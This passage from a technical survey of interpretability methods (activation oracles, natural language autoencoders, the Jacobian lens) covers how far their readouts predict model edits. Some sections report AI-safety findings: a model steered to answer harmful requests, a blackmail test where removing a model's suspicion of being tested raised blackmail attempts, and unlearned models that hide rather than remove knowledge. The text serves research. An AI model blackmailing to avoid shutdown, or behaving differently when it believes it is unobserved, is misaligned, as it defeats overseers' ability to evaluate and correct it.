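The readouts so far, which are a probe's score, a lens's list of tokens, or a short label for an SAE feature, give an editor little information. A verbaliser, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, can report things that nobody thought to build a probe for. Researchers can also change a word in the description, have a second model turn the new description into an activation, and steer the original model towards it. The edited description then serves as a prediction of what the model will do. Anthropic tried this in two experiments and it partly worked, even though most of the specific details in such descriptions are wrong.

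### Asking questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder to answer questions about activations. They gave Llama 3 8B an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question about the colour of the sky. Another model wrote questions and answers about how Llama would behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder, a copy of Llama, received each question along with activations from Llama's layer 15 and learned to give the right answer. The researchers often withheld the activations for the instruction, so the decoder had to detect the instruction's effect in the activations for the question about the sky.

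The decoder can also steer. A researcher picks a question and the answer they want, such as "Is the model biased?" and "No", and follows the gradient:

h ← h + η ∇ log P(answer | h, question)

Here η is the step size. This is the same method as editing through a probe, with a whole language model as the probe. In practice, though, Pan and colleagues used the gradient to update Llama's weights, so the model they steered was no longer frozen.

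On a test of social bias, this reduced how often Llama gave the stereotyped version of a sentence a higher probability, from 64.3% to 60.9%, where 50% would mean no preference. Ordinary preference training reached 61.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Steering towards personas such as a rogue chemist had a much larger effect. The model gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones.

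Pan and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that the decoder reads concepts correctly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Wang and Veitch showed with random attention heads that an edit found by optimisation can succeed without relying on an accurate reading.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained similar decoders on about a million examples. Many of these asked the decoder to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place an activation came from, which needs no labels. They insert an activation v by steering the oracle itself:

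h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The push is always scaled to the length of the oracle's own activation h, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers or the difference between two models' activations. The oracle beat other interpretability tools at finding information that models had been trained to hide. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often gives wrong answers and isn't trained to express uncertainty.

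*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to check and confidently made up details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced both vagueness and made-up details.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made answers easier to check by adding a bottleneck. An encoder reduces each activation a to its 16 strongest concepts out of 32,768:

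a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

TopK keeps only those 16, as in some SAEs, but this encoder learns to help the decoder predict the text that follows rather than to copy the activation. The decoder receives only a′, so anyone who doubts an answer can look up which concepts were active.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the decoder was asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. This is weak evidence for the decoder's answers, because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events.

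Llama often makes mistakes when comparing numbers such as 9.11 and 9.9. During these comparisons, the decoder's output referred to times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

These decoders learn partly from questions whose answers researchers already know, and a question can give away its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian might say yes just because the guess is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this with the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic released in May 2026. An NLA receives no question. It works with three copies of one language model:

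- The **target** stays frozen and supplies an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
- The **verbaliser** receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, which can be up to about 500 tokens long.
- The **reconstructor** reads only z and produces ĥ, an estimate of h.

Training scales every activation to a length of 1 and minimises the reconstruction loss

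L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

where E means the average over activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An untrained copy of the target can't make sense of an activation as input and writes nonsense. So Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that break off at a random point, and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
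2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes new descriptions and receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖² for each. Training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

The second stage needs reinforcement learning because the verbaliser produces discrete words, and the gradient of the reconstructor's error can't pass back through them.

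The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the verbaliser could learn a private code or copy the original text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. The descriptions sometimes quote the original text, but they are too short to reproduce a long text in full.

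### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

For their first edit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model starts the second line, repeatedly mentions rabbits, which suggests that the model has already planned its rhyme.

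To test this, they edited the description and steered with the result:

1. Replace "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor to get ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
3. Compute the difference, Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig.
4. Add it to the target's activation at the line break only:

h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

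Here α is relative to the activation, so α = 0.5 means a push half as long as h.

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes some of the reconstructor's error. Suppose the original description gives h + e, where e is the error, and the edited one gives h′ + e′, where h′ is what the activation would be if the model were planning "mouse". Then

Δ = (h′ − h) + (e′ − e)

and any error that both reconstructions share cancels. False statements that appear in both descriptions should partly cancel too.

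At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the steering worked only about half the time. One of the better results was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Others were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and one ended with a bracketed note that the context was slightly humorous.

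Even when the edit works exactly as intended, it spoils the couplet, because it changes the planned word but not the first line, and neither new ending rhymes with "grab it". Nothing in the description indicated this problem, although it is obvious when the poem is read aloud.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the failures. The plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. A second experiment supports the first explanation. Replacing the whole activation with ĥ_edit, rescaled to the original length, did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. On Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

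### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

The couplet edit has an alternative explanation. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so Δ might simply make "mouse" more likely in any text. Lens edits for "coffee" had the same problem. The second edit avoids it because the words it changes are not the words the model should write.

Here the user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but when the line is present it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The NLA's descriptions do mention the reward, most strongly at the bracket that closes the line of code.

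The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at that bracket, so that even numbers were penalised. They did this for five separately sampled descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average only at the bracket. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions and compared it with adding random vectors.

Steering made odd answers much more likely, more so than random vectors did, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures the model's belief about the reward, and that this belief then influences the number it gives.

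This is better evidence than the couplet, but a push towards "penalty" might make the model follow the user's instructions more carefully in general, rather than change its belief about the reward. Rewarding odd numbers while the user asks for an even one wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since both predict more obedience. A better test would reward odd numbers when the user also asks for an odd one. The edit should then push the model towards even numbers if it changes the belief, but the answers should stay odd if it only makes the model more obedient.

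The original behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt greatly changes how often the model gives even numbers, and tiny numerical differences in how the model runs can have the same effect. The researchers could not reproduce the set-up reliably through Anthropic's public API.

For both edits, the new description correctly predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. The descriptions didn't predict how strong the steering needed to be, and each experiment used a single prompt, so we don't know how well this works on new inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they weren't trying to outperform other steering methods.

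It is also unclear how much either edit depends on the verbaliser. The reconstructor turns text into activations, so it might produce a usable direction from any two passages where one says "rabbit" and the other says "mouse", even invented ones. Steering with invented passages as a control would show what the verbaliser's description adds, beyond helping the researcher choose which token to edit.

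### Invented details

The description of the couplet also contained "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses it as an example of the false details NLAs can produce. Errors like this are easy to catch by checking the prompt, but false claims about the model's reasoning could be just as common, and there is no text to check them against.

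Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the original text. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about other details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean royal records, for instance, a description named a real historical source that the text didn't mention.

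Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method. The evidence supports that advice for claims about the text, but extending it to claims about the model's reasoning requires a further assumption.

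Other researchers found more made-up claims from NLAs for smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The original text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the NLAs' claims. In one example, the text gave the real name of someone whose stage name is Jonn Hart, but an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave several different names, all wrong.

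This measure would also penalise a verbaliser for correctly reporting something the model had inferred but the text didn't state. Still, the descriptions were informative enough that a judge model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The difference might come from the models or the judges, but neither result suggests that more training of this kind will make descriptions more truthful.

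They also point out that the loss ignores some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly rules out up and down. The average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the verbaliser earns nothing for its accurate statement. In general, for activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible expected loss is

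2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between left and up, knowing that up is impossible now helps. This kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, but it can still reward them.

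In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims the reconstructor uses. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and measured the drop in reconstruction quality. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference, though the true figure is probably higher because the test has low sensitivity. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the gist.

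If changing a claim in a description barely affects the reconstruction, Δ is tiny and may be mostly noise. The steering formula divides by ‖Δ‖, so it scales up this noise to the same length as a meaningful edit. An editor should therefore check the size of Δ before steering. The couplet edit was a favourable case because it changed a theme that ran through the whole description.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, and in all five standard runs the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code. The reconstructor relied on particular false statements from the verbaliser, which were much less useful to a second reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser. None of the fixes that did not change the target model solved the problem. One fix that did work trains the target model so that simple probes can read chosen information from its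 activations, but the model is then no longer frozen.

### Starting from false statements

An NLA's warm start depends on Claude's guesses about what a model needs to know. In August 2026, researchers used Anthropic's code to test what happens if those guesses are wrong. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B normally. For another, they told Claude to write summaries containing only false statements. Another Claude model then judged whether the claims in the trained NLAs' descriptions were true of the original text.

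| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high FVE about whether the descriptions are true.

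Training did remove text that carried no information. In another run, the researchers added to every summary a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, probably because it used up tokens without helping the reconstructor. False statements remain if they vary with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn.

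Part of the explanation may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries, even when it invented everything around it. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score.

This experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and its normal NLA's descriptions were much less accurate than those from Anthropic's NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were far more accurate, despite its lower FVE of 0.61. The result shows that the accuracy of Anthropic's descriptions has to come from something other than the reconstruction loss, such as the warm start or the ability of the model being trained. It doesn't show that those descriptions are mostly nonsense.

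### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. A false description can pass this test, just as the nickname "Lofty" can identify a short man if everyone in his office calls him that.

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and found the same gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high score mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, and thought the descriptions were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

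Unlike reconstruction, editing can test whether the words in a description have their ordinary meanings. If "rabbit" stood for some unrelated property, the reconstructor could still recover the activation, but changing the word to "mouse" would be unlikely to put a mouse in the poem. The two successful edits are therefore some evidence that "rabbit" and "reward" had their ordinary meanings. Repeating the edits on the NLA that started from false summaries could strengthen this evidence. But if its false statements steered the model just as well, a successful edit would be weak evidence that the original description was true.

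## The Jacobian lens: swapping concepts inside the model

Editing a verbaliser's description takes two extra trained networks, and either can introduce details that the original model never represented. The Jacobian lens needs only one fixed matrix per layer, calculated from the frozen model, to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction, so a researcher can swap one word for another inside the model and predict the new answer from ordinary facts, such as how many legs an ant has.

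Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. They argue that the words it finds act like a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once. If they are right, a single direction for "France" should serve many different computations about France, which would make the model's behaviour easier to edit.

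### Building the lens

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change spreads through the later layers and, through attention, to later tokens. At any position t′ from t onwards, the final layer's activation changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix of derivatives in brackets is a Jacobian, and it differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text resembling a model's training data, and averaged:

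J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's own output layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the matrix that scores every token, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens. Each token's lens vector v is its row of W_U J_ℓ, and v·h gives the token's score, apart from the rescaling.

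Averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects that prompt's task. If the prompt is a question about how many legs a spider has, a push along the model's spider direction strongly affects the score for "8". In most other texts about spiders, the same push makes the word "spider" more likely and has little effect on the score for "8". Averaging keeps the recurring effect on "spider" and dilutes the effect on "8". It doesn't take much data, since a lens built from only ten prompts found hidden reasoning steps better than the logit lens or the tuned lens did.

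### Why it might edit better than a probe

A lens vector comes from how a push changes the output, whereas a probe's direction comes from what separates two sets of texts. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the behaviour depends on x₁ + x₂, so pushing along the perfect probe, (1, −1), does nothing. Pushing along the derivative of the behaviour, (1, 1), has the largest effect of any push of the same length.

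However, (1, 1) is a worse direction for reading the concept. The activation's dot product with (1, 1) is c + 2n, where c is the concept and n is noise. With the same noise as before, its sign matches c only 60% of the time.

Something similar happens in real models. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. But when Gurnee and colleagues removed its direction for the unstated intermediate step in a two-step question, the output probabilities changed about twice as much as when they removed the direction given by the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens tended to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

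*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, offers a good explanation. Researchers fit the tuned lens by regression, so it learns whatever tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that later layers have not yet reached. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which describe the effect of an infinitesimal push, too small to set off that further processing.

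One result in the paper makes some versions of this argument harder to sustain, because a direction found without measuring a causal effect can still edit well. The "template lens" averages the activations just before the model would say a word, subtracts the average for all words, and corrects for how activations usually vary. This is a linear classifier for whether the model is about to say the word. In swaps of single-token concepts, it performed about as well as the Jacobian lens, slightly better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on another. Both methods may edit well because they track what the model is disposed to say, whereas the probes that steered badly in earlier sections used labels for what a text contained.

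### One swap, step by step

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". It has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider concept with the ant concept inside the model should change the answer to "6".

1. Check that "spider" ranks highly in the lens at the middle layers.
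2. At each token, find the numbers c_spider and c_ant that bring c_spider v_spider + c_ant v_ant as close as possible to the activation h. These are the activation's coordinates along the two word vectors.
3. Exchange the two numbers and write the result back. Everything in h at right angles to both vectors stays as it was.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the top answer with the forecast.

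The model answered "6". A little algebra reduces steps 2 and 3 to

h ← h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

A swap is therefore ordinary steering along v_ant − v_spider, with a strength equal to the difference between the two coordinates in the reading. If the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the edit adds 4(v_ant − v_spider). Nobody has to search for the strength, which removes one of the most common obstacles to forecasting an edit. The formula also shows that a swap will fail if "spider" is barely present, because the two coordinates are then nearly equal and the edit is close to zero.

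Unlike the lens edits for "coffee", this edit doesn't include the answer it should produce. It could still change the answer directly if the vector for "spider" happened to contain some of the vector for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the hidden step before it has computed the answer. The review accepts this for Claude, but reports that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

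Other swaps had more surprising but still predictable effects. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another test, the same edit, swapping France for China, changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

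### How often swaps work

A swap counts as a success in these tests only if the predicted answer becomes the model's top choice.

| Test | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Two-step facts | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Two-step facts | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Facts about countries | Sonnet 4.5 | 42 of 48 |
| Relations between numbers | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 48 |
| Countries, months, animals and numbers together | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 |
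| The same, with a push twice as strong | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 |

Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases overall. They mostly failed where the original concept was weak in the lens before the edit, as we would expect from the formula. An editor can measure that strength beforehand, so the readout gives some warning of which edits will fail. All the number swaps failed, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

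Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens captures the part of a representation that affects the model's answer. They built a direction for each hidden step without using the lens, from a difference in average activations, and split it into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not restore the concept in those coordinates, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This is the paper's best evidence that the lens finds an unusually good target for editing, since most of the direction a conventional method finds has little effect of its own.

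The right layer to edit depends on the computation. When Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. The researchers then changed each value with ordinary difference-in-means vectors. Changing 21 affected the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. These match the layers where each number appeared in the lens, so, unlike with causal tracing and ROME, the lens was a good guide to where to edit.

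The same edit can have opposite effects at different layers. In one test, a sentence hinted at France without naming it, and the model was asked either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" at late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at early workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Suppressing the word seems to require the early representation.

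### When a readable concept has no effect

A concept can appear clearly in the lens even when the model doesn't use it for the task. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish, then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it processed the question that followed. When asked to name the language, its answer was French. When asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks.

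Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace supports reporting and flexible reasoning, while well-practised processing bypasses it. They admit that they can't predict whether a new task will use the workspace.

They also tried suppressing the workspace as a whole. Only about 25 lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time, so at each token the researchers removed the ten strongest, except those for words the model was about to say, across a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They didn't delete a fixed subspace, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions and together the vectors can span the entire residual stream.

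Even with the widest band, Sonnet did about as well as before on sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, finding answers in a passage, and the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on translation, summarising, writing sonnets and TriviaQA fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge much as MMLU does, but the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it, and it would have been hard to guess that this difference mattered so much. Accuracy on school maths problems dropped far less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then on the page.

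### Removing the suspicion of a test

A more consequential prediction concerns a well-known safety test in which an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't blackmail him, but as it reads the emails, the lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional". If suspecting a test helps restrain the model, removing that suspicion should make blackmail more likely.

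Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for 28 such tokens throughout the workspace layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180.

The forecast was right about the direction of the change, but nothing in the readout indicated its size. 93% of the edited runs still contained no blackmail, and the model often gave ethical reasons for declining. The review also raises doubts about the mechanism. Removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that hasn't written down its suspicion may reason differently afterwards. The edit could therefore have worked by changing the text rather than an unstated belief. Banning the same words from the output, without editing the activations, would be an easy way to test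 this.

In the same scenario, the lens described one SAE feature more usefully than a label based on the feature's most active passages would have. Those passages were technical and scientific prose, so the label would probably have been "technical exposition". The lens decoded the feature's direction as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the feature was turned down, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. We would expect that effect from the lens's reading, but not from the label "technical exposition".

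A training experiment led to a similar prediction. The researchers fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, where an agent had planted a fake software bug and had to report on its progress, training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The result was less clear in a second test, on hidden instructions to deceive users. Removing the vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase was unrelated to the new training.

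### Limits of the lens

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it appears as "black" and the reader has to guess the rest. The template lens can represent longer words, provided they are on a list prepared in advance. When Sonnet was asked for the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake, its answer changed from Russian to German after the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven. Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not work. Even with longer words, a list of concepts doesn't show how they relate to one another.

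In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readings are mostly noise. The model may not have formed any reportable concepts by then, or the average Jacobian may be a poor guide so far from the output. Some readings at later layers also make no sense.

The lens is also a linear approximation. It relies on derivatives, which describe the effects of very small changes, so it may be less accurate for a change as large as a swap. According to the review, errors are likely to do more harm in editing than in reading. Ablating a slightly wrong direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error.

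One source of error is that some token positions have very noisy derivatives, which spoil a plain average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and combines the results with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The lens is still one matrix per layer. It finds hidden steps of reasoning more reliably, but it has not yet been shown to improve edits.

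### Reproductions on open models

The reviewer reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. They also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous text, like a line of verse that could pass for prose. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. This result is preliminary, and the reviewer notes that steering might simply be damaging the model.

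A hobbyist can compute a lens. *JLence*, an independent version, runs on an Apple laptop and works with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion weights. Its derivatives match the measured effects of small pushes to within about 1–2%. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, hosts an interactive version of the lens for open models.

A reader commenting on the review tested the ready-made lens for Qwen 2.5 7B by using it to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript, and the gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. This is a reason for caution about using the lens as a monitor, but it has little bearing on swaps.

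### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

The lens can also read parts of the model itself. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Each neuron has a fixed vector w and a number a that the model computes from the context, so it is in effect a built-in steering vector with strength a. Multiplying w by the Jacobian and decoding the result shows which words the neuron promotes.

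Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what they respond to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

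*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared neurons with trained tools on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the texts that activate them, automated descriptions and the lens's readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

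So labelled examples improved detection but didn't improve control much, as AxBench would lead us to expect. The comparison doesn't isolate the lens's contribution, because the selection also used other information. A neuron that steers as well as a trained vector may also share its weaknesses, including the need to find a steering strength that works.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore stop giving an answer and pass a test of whether the edit worked while its weights still contain the facts behind the answer.

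## Testing whether readouts predict behaviour

Few of the studies so far recorded a forecast before making an edit, and those that did covered few tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting on more than a thousand cases. They found that giving an AI agent tools for reading a model's activations didn't help it predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. The result is more credible because Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and two co-authors helped lead the work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

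An explanation of a model's behaviour meets the standard of counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Someone editing the model's behaviour needs something close to this from a readout.

### Collecting the experiments

The team built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

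1. **Sample.** Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the system collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
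4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes, without assuming that these explanations are right. They turn each outcome into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by 50 points or more, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying.

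### Two misleading names

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns

floor(random() × max) + min

Here random() is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said the result would be from 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator tried these edits, among others:

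| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names, not the surrounding script, evidently cause the error. Their combined effect would be hard to forecast from either name alone. Keeping only "min" adds about 14 percentage points to the 3% error rate with neutral names, and keeping only "max" adds about 4. If these effects added up, both names together would produce the error about 21% of the time, but they produce it 87% of the time.

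### Reading the transcript was enough

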